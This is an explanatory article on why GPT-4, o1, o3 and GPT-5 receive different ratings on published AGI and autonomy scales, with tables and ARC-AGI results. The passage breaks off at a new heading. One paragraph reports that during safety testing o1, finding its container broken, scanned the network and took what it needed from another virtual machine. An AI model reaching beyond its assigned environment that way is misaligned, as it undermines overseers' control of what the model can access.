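# Why the same AI model is rated differently on different AGI and autonomy scales

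## What level schemes are and what it means to place a model on one

A level scheme is a published scale that measures AI systems' progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) or full autonomy, using ordered levels or a score. AGI means, roughly, an AI as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, though the schemes define it differently. A placement is a claim that a system is at a particular level of a scheme on a particular date. Placements of the same model can differ widely. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, is "Emerging AGI" on Google DeepMind's scale, a first-stage chatbot on OpenAI's own, and 27% of an AGI on a third. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that GPT-4 and its rivals were already AGI.

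People have also placed three later OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, on level schemes. The models differ in kind, which adds to the difficulty of rating them. GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023 (Willison, 2023). *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a model that takes in images and text, produces text, and scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. A preview of o1 followed on September 12, 2024. *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) reports that its name inside the company had been "Strawberry". OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, which makes it a reasoning model (OpenAI, 2024). At release it could not browse the web or accept uploaded files.

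OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3, on April 16, 2025. It could use every tool in ChatGPT, including web search and a Python interpreter (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since withdrawn it from ChatGPT. GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, is a system rather than a single model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them.

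### The schemes

Graded scales of automation are decades older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a proposal for sorting companies' in-house AI systems by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operating undersea equipment. It also cites the SAE levels of driving automation, which run up to the fully self-driving car, as evidence that regulation can be based on such a scale.

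*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) takes the driving levels as a precedent for Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, first posted in 2023. The scheme has two axes. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Each system therefore gets a level and a column, narrow or general, so a chess program can rank near the top of the narrow column without being any sort of AGI.

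| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
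| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate English speakers, not with everybody's. Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and older coverage still uses that name. A system earns a level in the general column by reaching that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks and how many. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*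 listed those gaps and the lack of any method for establishing the human baseline. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks was still an active area of research.

OpenAI's scale reached the public through the press in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* passed on the definitions from a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language.
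2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes stage 2 more fully as a system that can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no access to tools. She also points out that none of the five stages is labeled AGI. OpenAI's leaders told staff at the time that the company's systems were at stage 1 and about to reach stage 2. Neither report contains a test for any stage, so outsiders could not check the claim.

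*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives AI systems a percentage score instead of a level. By its definition, an AGI handles at least as wide a range of mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and at least as well. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10%, drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. The first three domains are general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The fourth is on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems that learned routines can't solve. Three more cover memory: working memory is holding and manipulating information in active attention, long-term memory storage is continuing to learn from recent experience, and long-term memory retrieval is recalling facts fluently without making them up. The last three are visual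 processing, auditory processing, and speed at simple tasks such as reading, copying text or reacting to a signal.

A system that solves all the tasks scores 100% and is by definition an AGI. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. People grade the tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders could reach different totals.

Some scales rate agents rather than general intelligence. Agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions over several steps towards a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026) complain in *Defining AI Agents* that the word has no standard definition; OpenAI and Anthropic stress different properties. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's remaining role, which goes from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The TrustX framework has adopted these levels, on the principle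 that more autonomy calls for stricter governance.

### Capability levels and autonomy levels

A capability level concerns how well a system can perform. An autonomy level concerns how much it does without a person deciding or approving. Morris and colleagues keep the two apart and give autonomy its own scale of six steps:

- Level 0, no AI: people do everything.
- Level 1, AI as a tool: a person controls the task and hands over routine sub-tasks.
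- Level 2, AI as a consultant: the AI does substantial work, but only on request.
- Level 3, AI as a collaborator: person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals.
- Level 4, AI as an expert: the AI drives the work, and people guide it or take on parts.
- Level 5, AI as an agent: the AI is fully autonomous.

The level names are easy to confuse. "Expert" is both capability level 3 and autonomy level 4 in the same paper. "Consultant" is the AI's role on DeepMind's scale but the user's role on Feng and colleagues', so it implies a fairly passive AI on the first scale and a fairly independent one on the second.

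Morris and colleagues argue that better capabilities make higher levels of autonomy possible but do not determine which level is used. They think an Emerging AGI is likely good enough to serve as a consultant, while a fully autonomous agent probably requires an Exceptional AGI. Someone with an Exceptional AGI could still choose to run it as a tool. Feng and colleagues go further and treat autonomy as a design decision. They show how a developer could build an agent at any of their five levels while keeping the model, tools and user request the same. They also argue that weak systems can be autonomous, giving the example of an agent that can only call a calculator but works through large volumes of calculations in the background without supervision.

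Autonomy and capability are distinct concepts, but a test of autonomy can end up measuring capability too. Feng and colleagues propose letting an agent attempt a set of tasks alone and rating it level 5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a user helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches that rate, and the amount of help determines the level. A stronger model needs less help, so switching to one without changing the agent's design may well raise the measured autonomy level.

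OpenAI's stages combine capability and autonomy in one scale. Reasoners is a capability stage, while Agents is at least partly about acting independently. A system that could act with tools but solved problems no better than a schoolchild would have no obvious place on the scale. Axios remarked that neither OpenAI's five levels nor Google's refer to AI acting without human direction. That is fair about DeepMind's capability levels, but it leaves out the autonomy scale in the same paper.

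### The parts of a placement

Placing a model on a level scheme involves eight choices, whether or not the rater states them. The table shows those choices for DeepMind's rating of ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI.

| Part | The question | ChatGPT as an "Emerging AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Thing rated | Which model, product or set-up? | ChatGPT, a product, with no model version given |
| Abilities counted | What does the system have to be able to do? | a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills; no list |
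| Reference group | Compared with whom? | an unskilled person for level 1, skilled adults from level 2 up |
| Evidence | What results support the verdict? | the authors' own estimate, which they call approximate; no benchmark |
| Aggregation rule | How do many results become one? | the level that the system reaches on most tasks |
| Cut-off | Where does the next level start? | at the median skilled adult, on an unspecified share of tasks |
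| Rater | Who decided? | eight researchers at Google DeepMind |
| Date | As of when? | September 2023 |

Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models of the day wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but performed most tasks, such as mathematics and those requiring factual accuracy, at the Emerging level. The overall rating is Emerging because it depends on the level a model reaches on most tasks. Applying that rating to GPT-4 requires a further assumption, because the table lists ChatGPT without identifying the model behind it.

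Changing any of the eight parts can change the verdict, and the cut-off is probably the least precise part of this one. "Most tasks" could mean anything over half, but elsewhere in the paper Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high, though probably short of 100%, and they decline to fix a number. Suppose a system matches the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks. If the cut-off is half the tasks, the system is a Competent AGI, the level they think best fits many earlier ideas of AGI, but if the cut-off is 90%, it is only Emerging.

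A model's rating can also depend on which version is rated and how well it is prompted. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2 is at the Expert level, but add that it may be only Competent in practice because most people cannot write the prompts that get the best out of it. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4 zero for visual processing, although OpenAI announced it as a model that accepts images. That score better fits a text-only version of GPT-4.

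GPT-4 scores zero for both visual and auditory processing, so all 27 of its points come from the other eight domains. Removing vision and hearing and rescaling the rest to 100 raises its score from 27% to about 34%. GPT-5 earns 10 points from those two domains, so its score rises only from 57% to about 59%. Someone who thinks of AGI as working through text alone could reasonably prefer the rescaled scores.

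The date of a placement is easier to overlook than any other part of it. The September 2025 revision of Morris and colleagues' paper includes the new name for level 4, but it still rates ChatGPT as Emerging "as of this writing in September 2023" and still lists Competent AGI as not yet achieved. A reader who skips the date will mistake a judgement on the models of 2023 for one on the models of 2025.

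### Levels and percentages

DeepMind's and OpenAI's schemes use ordered levels, which show which of two systems ranks higher but not how far apart they are. Level 4 is not twice level 2, and the step from Emerging to Competent may not be as long as the step from Competent to Expert. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, especially once a system can learn new skills. A model could also improve a great deal on a third of all tasks and remain Emerging, because its performance on the other two thirds would still determine its level.

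A percentage picks up gains of that kind, but it treats every point as interchangeable. Hendrycks and colleagues add ten domain scores, each from 0 to 10, so a point gained in mathematics makes up for a point missing in memory. They note that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, and that it would then have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. A rule that set a minimum for each domain would fail that system. GPT-5's score of 57% also doesn't mean that it is 57% of the way to a full score in time or effort, since the missing points may be much harder to gain than the ones it already has.

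The two kinds of number are also easy to confuse because both are out of 100. Performing at DeepMind's 50th percentile on a task means doing better than half of the adults who have the skill. GPT-5's 57% is the share of points it earned on a list of tasks, so it does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults. Nor can it show whether GPT-5 has reached the Competent level, which depends on a comparison with skilled people that Hendrycks and colleagues did not make.

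Language models tend to have jagged profiles, very strong in some domains and weak or absent in others, and a single level or total conceals this. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the ten domain scores together with the sum. Morris and colleagues ask developers to state in each model's documentation which tasks the model performs at which level.

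## How GPT-4 was rated

The first well-known assessment of GPT-4 came from Microsoft in March 2023, the month OpenAI released the model. Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues experimented with an early version while OpenAI was still developing it, and reported their findings in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system (quoted in Baum and Villasenor, 2023, *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*). They based this judgement on both the range and the quality of its abilities. GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in fields from mathematics and coding to medicine and law without special prompting, and they considered its performance close to human.

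Bubeck and colleagues made a hedged claim about an unreleased version of GPT-4, but other writers have broadened it. Morris and colleagues mention experts who believe that "sparks" of AGI are present in the latest generation of language models, which extends the claim to GPT-4's rivals. Baum and Villasenor describe AGI as a superintelligent AI recognizable from science fiction. Bubeck and colleagues can't have meant that, since their evidence was that GPT-4 came close to what people can do.

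Morris and colleagues also cite the Sparks paper as an example of qualitative evaluation, in which people try a system on open-ended tasks and judge the results. They suspect that such tasks resemble real work more closely than standard benchmarks do, although they are harder to score. But the verdict "incomplete" does not specify how far GPT-4 was from AGI, so people can accept it whether they think GPT-4 was nearly there or had barely begun.

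### "Already here"

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, write that the leading language models have already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. They predict that people will one day recognize these models as "the first true examples of AGI".

They list five respects in which the models are general:

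- Topics: the training text covers anything people have written about online.
- Tasks: the same model can answer questions, translate, summarize, make decisions and call other services to take actions.
- Modalities: the most popular models handle images and text, and some systems also process audio and video or connect to a robot's sensors.
- Languages: large models converse in dozens of them and translate between pairs for which the training data held no example translations.
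- Instructability: a model can take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

The argument depends mostly on the last item. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatment, and the chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess. In-context learning extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task a user can describe, including ones its designers never thought of. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare this change to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but historians count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it for any calculation.

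The essay never mentions GPT-4. Its examples are ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, and ChatGPT at the time ran GPT-4 for paying subscribers and GPT-3.5 for everyone else. Morris and colleagues added GPT-4 in their summary of the essay, which lists "mid-2023 deployments of GPT-4, Bard, Llama 2, and Claude". The essay's argument applies to GPT-4 and equally to much weaker models.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the essay about a week after it appeared. He later co-wrote the paper that gave GPT-4 a score of 27%. However, Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four academics in San Diego have since argued in a Comment for *Nature* that AGI has arrived.

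### DeepMind's answer

A more detailed objection came from inside Google weeks after the essay. *Levels of AGI*, first posted by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues on November 4, 2023, accepts that generality is crucial to AGI but argues that it must be combined with a measure of performance. If a language model can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct, they write, "its generality is not yet sufficiently performant". They therefore treat Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI as a description of their lowest AGI level, Emerging.

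Agüera y Arcas and Norvig published their essay first, so they don't respond to the objection directly, but their argument offers a reply. They take "general" to mean generality. In their view, the models already count as generally intelligent in the ordinary sense of both words, and the models' mistakes are a separate matter. They acknowledge that models invent court cases and get simple arithmetic wrong, but they think that fixing every such flaw, including the ones people share, would mean building a superintelligence, which is a different project.

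The two sides define generality differently. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call a system general if it isn't confined to the tasks its engineers had in mind, so GPT-4's arithmetic errors don't count against its generality. Morris and colleagues' definition requires choosing a standard of performance before measuring generality. Arithmetic errors count against GPT-4's generality under this definition because they can take arithmetic off the list of tasks it has mastered.

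The point about human mistakes is a good answer only to someone who demands a faultless AGI, which Morris and colleagues don't. They say that individual people also perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent, and their Competent level requires only the performance of the median skilled adult. A model that invents court cases falls short of the median lawyer at legal research, whatever "general" means. The ENIAC comparison has a similar weakness, because most definitions of AGI include some comparison with people, while a general-purpose computer doesn't have to match a person at anything.

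Morris and colleagues leave their own cut-off open, but their answer is still more useful for rating GPT-4 than Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's. The test in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay distinguishes language models from Deep Blue but not from one another, so LLaMA passes it on the same footing as the best version of ChatGPT. They seem to have recognized this problem, since they want general intelligence treated as "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition". That is hard to reconcile with their title, "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here".

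### Two cells in one table

Morris and colleagues name GPT-4 when they discuss the essay but not in their own table of levels, where the Emerging AGI cell lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini. The Gemini entry cites an announcement from December 2023, although they date their judgement to September. In the early version of the paper, they base the example placements on the published literature or experience with deployed systems.

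The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind* reported that "a capable LLM like GPT-4" stood at level 1 of five. Morris and colleagues do not name GPT-4 at this level, but the inference is safe. They apply the level to frontier language models as a group, with a list of examples that ends in "etc.", and GPT-4 was certainly a frontier model in September 2023. Still, anyone who quotes DeepMind as having rated GPT-4 is quoting The Decoder's interpretation.

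Morris and colleagues also list state-of-the-art language models under Competent Narrow AI, next to Siri and IBM's Watson, "for a subset of tasks", with short essays and simple coding as examples. GPT-4 therefore belongs in two cells of the same scheme, as a level 1 general AI overall and a level 2 narrow AI for tasks such as writing short essays.

The two entries are consistent because Morris and colleagues attach each level to a set of tasks, and they say that a general system at one level may reach higher levels on some of its tasks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. DeepMind's standard for Expert (level 3) is the 90th percentile of skilled adults, so GPT-4 could arguably be rated Expert at taking that exam. The result would not justify a broader rating, because taking a bar exam is a small part of a lawyer's work.

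The second entry also shows that DeepMind and the essay use "narrow" very differently. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call a system narrow when engineers trained it for a predetermined set of tasks, so a language model can't be narrow in their sense, no matter what a user asks it to do. In DeepMind's table, the same model is narrow or general depending on which of its tasks the rater looks at. Two headlines could put GPT-4 at "level 2" and "level 1" and both be correct, provided that each specified the narrow or general column.

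### OpenAI and its critics

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, brought the question to court when he sued the company. Musk's *Complaint* (2024) was filed in San Francisco on February 29, 2024. The press report *Elon Musk Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'Flagrant Breaches' of Contract* quotes it as saying, "On information and belief, GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm." "On information and belief" is legal wording for something the plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* explains that the claim mattered because Musk alleged that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement, which he said committed it to developing AGI for the benefit of humanity.

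In his suit, Musk reached the same conclusion as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did in their essay, but he based it on exam results that OpenAI had published. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already warned against that kind of evidence. When a person passes a law exam, they argue, we can assume the person has broad competence, but developers often tune a model to the types of question on the test.

OpenAI replied within days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI leadership rejects Elon Musk lawsuit* quotes from a memo to staff by Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon denied that GPT-4 was an AGI. He described an AGI as a highly autonomous system able to "devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges" and wrote that "GPT-4 can't do that."

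Kwon's definition differs from the one in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that took over most office work without solving any longstanding problem would do much better by the charter than by Kwon's memo. The difference hardly matters for GPT-4, which met neither standard. Morris and colleagues match the charter's threshold to their level 4, three levels above where they placed ChatGPT. Musk and Kwon both had an interest in the rating, since GPT-4 being an AGI would have helped Musk's case and hurt OpenAI's, so their verdicts add little to the evidence about the model.

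OpenAI's five-stage scale became public four months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that executives had presented it at a staff meeting on Tuesday, July 9, 2024. According to a company spokesperson, they told employees that OpenAI believed it was at the first stage and on the cusp of the second, Reasoners. This rating applied to the company, or to "the kind of AI available today", and the spokesperson gave no separate rating for GPT-4. GPT-4 falls under stage one because it was among the models behind OpenAI's products.

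At the same meeting, the leadership demonstrated a research project that used GPT-4. OpenAI thought the project showed some new skills that rose to the level of human-like reasoning, according to a person familiar with the discussion who wasn't authorized to speak to the press. When asked about this, the spokesperson said only that the company is always testing new capabilities internally. The report therefore relies on the company for the rating and on an anonymous source for the demonstration.

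If both accounts are right, OpenAI called itself a stage-one company while showing its staff a GPT-4 system with some of the skills that define stage two. These accounts are consistent if the stage describes what OpenAI sold and the demonstration showed what it was working on. The demonstration still makes GPT-4's stage-one rating less certain, but it can't support a stage-two rating for the released model because Bloomberg didn't report what the researchers had added to GPT-4.

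GPT-4's rating also depends on how stage three of OpenAI's scale is worded. Axios described stage three as systems that can take actions, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already said that the models of 2023 could do this by calling other services. A generous reader could therefore move GPT-4 from stage one to stage three. Bloomberg's version rules GPT-4 out because it requires a system that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf. OpenAI told Bloomberg that the levels were a work in progress and might change.

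### The verdicts side by side

In October 2025, more than two and a half years after GPT-4's release, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it a score of 27%, with zeros in four of their ten domains. They count only a score of 100% as AGI, so GPT-4 did not qualify. The score leaves out specialized economic know-how, and they say it doesn't directly predict automation, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 could do 27% of somebody's job.

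| Date | Rater | Verdict | Stated grounds | Was GPT-4 named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Bubeck and colleagues, Microsoft | "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI | near-human results on new problems in many fields | yes, in an early version |
| October 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | among "the first true examples of AGI" | generality, above all in-context learning | no, ChatGPT was |
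| November 2023 | Morris and colleagues, Google DeepMind | "Emerging AGI", and Competent Narrow AI for some tasks | Competent at short essays and simple code, Emerging at most tasks | not in the table |
| February 2024 | Musk | "an AGI algorithm" | exam results | yes |
| March 2024 | Kwon, OpenAI | not an AGI | can't devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges | yes |
| July 2024 | OpenAI executives | first of five levels, close to the second | today's AI converses but does not yet solve problems at a human level | no, the company rated itself |
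| October 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | 27% of the way to a full AGI score | tasks in ten cognitive domains | yes |

Five of these seven verdicts could all be true, because the same model could be an incomplete early version of an AGI, an Emerging AGI, a first-stage chatbot, a system that can't solve longstanding problems and a system that scores 27%. None of the five raters claims that GPT-4 matched people in every area. The disagreement between "Emerging AGI" and Kwon's flat denial is mostly about labels, because Morris and colleagues apply the term AGI to systems well below the standard in most earlier definitions.

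The other two verdicts, from Musk and from Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, conflict with those denials at least in wording. GPT-4 can't be an AGI and also 27% of one if "AGI" has a single meaning. Most of the conflict with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay disappears once each rater's definition replaces the word, because a model can do tasks its designers didn't list and still lack most of the abilities of an educated adult. Musk and Kwon are harder to reconcile because they disagreed about whether GPT-4 was an AGI for the purposes of the same alleged agreement, and a court could not have accepted both answers.

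Some raters also disagree about what GPT-4 could do, and choosing a definition of AGI doesn't settle that. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write that frontier models "perform competently" at nearly any information task that people can pose in words and measure. Morris and colleagues found the same generation of models below their Competent level on most tasks. The gap narrows if Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use "competently" loosely, as their remarks about bad arithmetic suggest. If they mean the standard of a median skilled adult, one of the two assessments is wrong.

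The sharpest conflict is over new problems. Bubeck and colleagues based their verdict partly on GPT-4's ability to solve novel and difficult tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for on-the-spot reasoning, their domain for new problems. The tests may differ in difficulty, the model versions may differ too, and a zero on a scale of whole points doesn't prove that GPT-4 never solved a new problem. Still, a reader can't take both findings at face value, even though the overall verdicts, "incomplete" and 27%, fit each other well.

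## How o1, o3 and GPT-5 were rated

Within a week of the release of o1's preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, placed the model on the company's own five-stage scale. At a T-Mobile event in San Francisco on September 18, 2024, he said that o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from the first stage to the beginning of the second, Reasoners. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* reports that he also compared o1 with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and told the audience to expect large improvements. McKay (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level Three AI*, summarizes the talk a little more cautiously, describing chatbots as the "current state" and reasoners as "emerging with O1".

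Altman was firmer in October at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. In the recording published as Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), he says that OpenAI "clearly got to level two" with o1. Within a few weeks, he had moved his rating of the o1 preview from the beginning of stage two to clearly in it, although OpenAI had not released a new version since the T-Mobile event. The full model came out only in December.

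Altman did not think stage two amounted to AGI. He told the DevDay audience that o1 "doesn't feel AGI like in a few important ways", and that most of them probably wouldn't call a stage-three system an AGI either. He said OpenAI used levels because the word AGI had become overloaded.

### Did o1 meet the test for stage two?

Fortune (2024) applies the doctorate standard for stage two to "basic problem-solving tasks", which is strange because a doctorate makes little difference to basic problems. The definition might only require a system to handle ordinary problems as well as an educated adult, or it might require a system to match specialists in their own subjects, which is much harder. The shorter definition Axios reported, "human-level problem-solving", doesn't make clear which is meant.

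On either reading, the obvious experiment is to give the same problems to o1 and to people with doctorates, allow neither to use tools, and compare the answers. Altman mentioned no such comparison at DevDay. He called o1 "a very smart model" and said that it could do impressive tasks, but both claims could be true of a system that falls well short of a person with a doctorate. The ban on tools suited the preview version of o1, which couldn't browse the web.

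One episode from OpenAI's safety testing looks more like stage three, Agents. OpenAI had told o1 to exploit a vulnerability in a piece of software, but the container (an isolated environment) running the software had stopped working. According to Axios, o1 scanned the network and found the information it needed on another virtual machine. This is certainly acting with tools, but it is one incident in a test, and stage three, as Bloomberg describes it, requires a system that can act on a user's behalf for several days.

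Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, rated o1 far higher than Altman did. In December 2024, a few days after the full release, he wrote on X that "we have already achieved AGI and it's even more clear with O1", as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*. Windows Central quotes his standard as "better than most humans at most tasks". He conceded that OpenAI had not built a system better than every human at every task.

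Kazemi was giving his own opinion, so his statement doesn't show that OpenAI rated o1 as an AGI. The words "even more clear" also suggest that he would have called an earlier model AGI. If so, we can learn little from his verdict about what o1 added. Altman may have moved closer to this view by the end of that year. Windows Central reproduces a post on X reporting that he said o1 "seems close" to AGI. But the post is someone else's summary of his remarks, and the same article reports that he still put the company at the second level.

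### The December results for o3

Most of the early argument about o3 was about ARC-AGI-1, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. It is a set of puzzles, not a level scheme. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that the puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting and the persistence of objects. Every puzzle is different, so the test is meant to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before.

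OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI test, had tried the model on 100 unpublished puzzles at two settings that OpenAI chose. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples, or attempts, per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing power.

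Both scores were far above those of OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-4 had scored close to zero, and its successor GPT-4o had reached 5%. Researchers disagree about whether GPT-4 could solve new problems, and its result here fits the zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave it for on-the-spot reasoning much better than it fits Bubeck and colleagues' enthusiastic assessment.

There are several reasons to be careful with the o3 scores:

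- OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the test's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tried a version without that training, so it couldn't tell how much of the gain came from practice.
- The puzzles are fairly shallow. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the test, notes that most of them take only one or two steps of reasoning.
- Brute force can solve many of them. Chollet and colleagues report that the entries in a 2020 contest, between them, solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by searching through huge numbers of simple programs.

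The last point is weaker than it looks. ARC Prize denies that o3 merely applied brute force, and 75.7% is well above 49%. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through chains of reasoning written in ordinary language, with the underlying language model guiding the search. He admitted that this was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how the model worked.

The cost of running o3 is also uncertain. ARC Prize now estimates $26 per puzzle for the cheaper setting and $4,560 for the more expensive one, based on the prices of a later model, o3-pro. Chollet and colleagues give $200 and $20,000. By either estimate, o3 cost more than the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people. None of the level schemes covered so far takes cost into account, so a system could in principle earn a placement even if nobody would pay what it costs to run at that level.

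### Why ARC Prize said no

Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* that o3's score was high enough for some people to ask immediately whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Chollet answered with an unequivocal no. He called o3 a big milestone on the way to AGI but said it still couldn't solve a fair number of simple tasks. Even at the expensive setting, o3 failed about 9% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, which ARC Prize describes as straightforward for people.

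ARC Prize says its test should not be treated as proof of AGI. A high score shows that a system can adapt to new puzzles of one kind. Chollet instead proposed that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. He expected that on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test ARC Prize was preparing, o3 would score below 30% even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95%. If he was right, o3 did not meet his criterion.

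DeepMind's scheme contains a similar rule. Morris and colleagues write that identifying tasks that people can typically do but a system can't do adequately is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. But they expect the share of tasks needed for a level to be slightly less than 100%. A family of puzzles that o3 couldn't solve would therefore rule it out as an AGI under Chollet's criterion, but might not under DeepMind's scheme if o3 did well on nearly everything else.

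### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 preview that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 differed from the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, whose *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The released o3 could process images, while the preview handled only text. OpenAI tuned the released model for chat and other products and did not train it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, although its training data probably included some. The released model also used less computing power than the preview.

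The released model did much worse on the first test and barely registered on its successor, which ARC Prize had brought out in March 2025:

| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | |
| Released, April 2025 | low reasoning | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released, April 2025 | medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% |
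| Released, April 2025 | high reasoning | too few answers to score | too few answers to score |

The medium score on ARC-AGI-1 is slightly harsh because o3 returned only 93 of the 100 answers and ARC Prize marked the missing ones wrong. Excluding them would raise the score from 53% to about 57%, still far below the preview's. At the high setting, o3 returned only 37 answers. ARC Prize declined to score them because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so its accuracy on those 37 would have overstated its performance on the full set.

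The 87.5% score cited for o3 came from a model and a budget that ChatGPT users never had. It is a fair measure of what OpenAI could get out of a reasoning model in December 2024 when cost was not a constraint, but a poor guide to how the product performs.

By May 14, 2025, o3 at medium reasoning had scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful, since a system can pick up a few points by accident. So the result doesn't show that o3 was any better at these puzzles than o1-pro, a variant of o1 that scored 0.9%. But o3 was far behind people. Members of the public with no special training completed 66% of the test items they attempted, and every puzzle was solved by at least two people.

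The same results cast some doubt on OpenAI's placement of o1. On ARC-AGI-1, o1-pro scored 23.3% at its low setting, while the two people who first checked the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. If stage two means human-level problem-solving of every kind, o1-pro's score is far too low. Altman could reasonably reply that colored grids are one kind of problem and that o1 was built for mathematics, science and code. But then the definition of stage two would need to list the problems that count, and neither published definition does.

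### "I think it is AGI, seriously"

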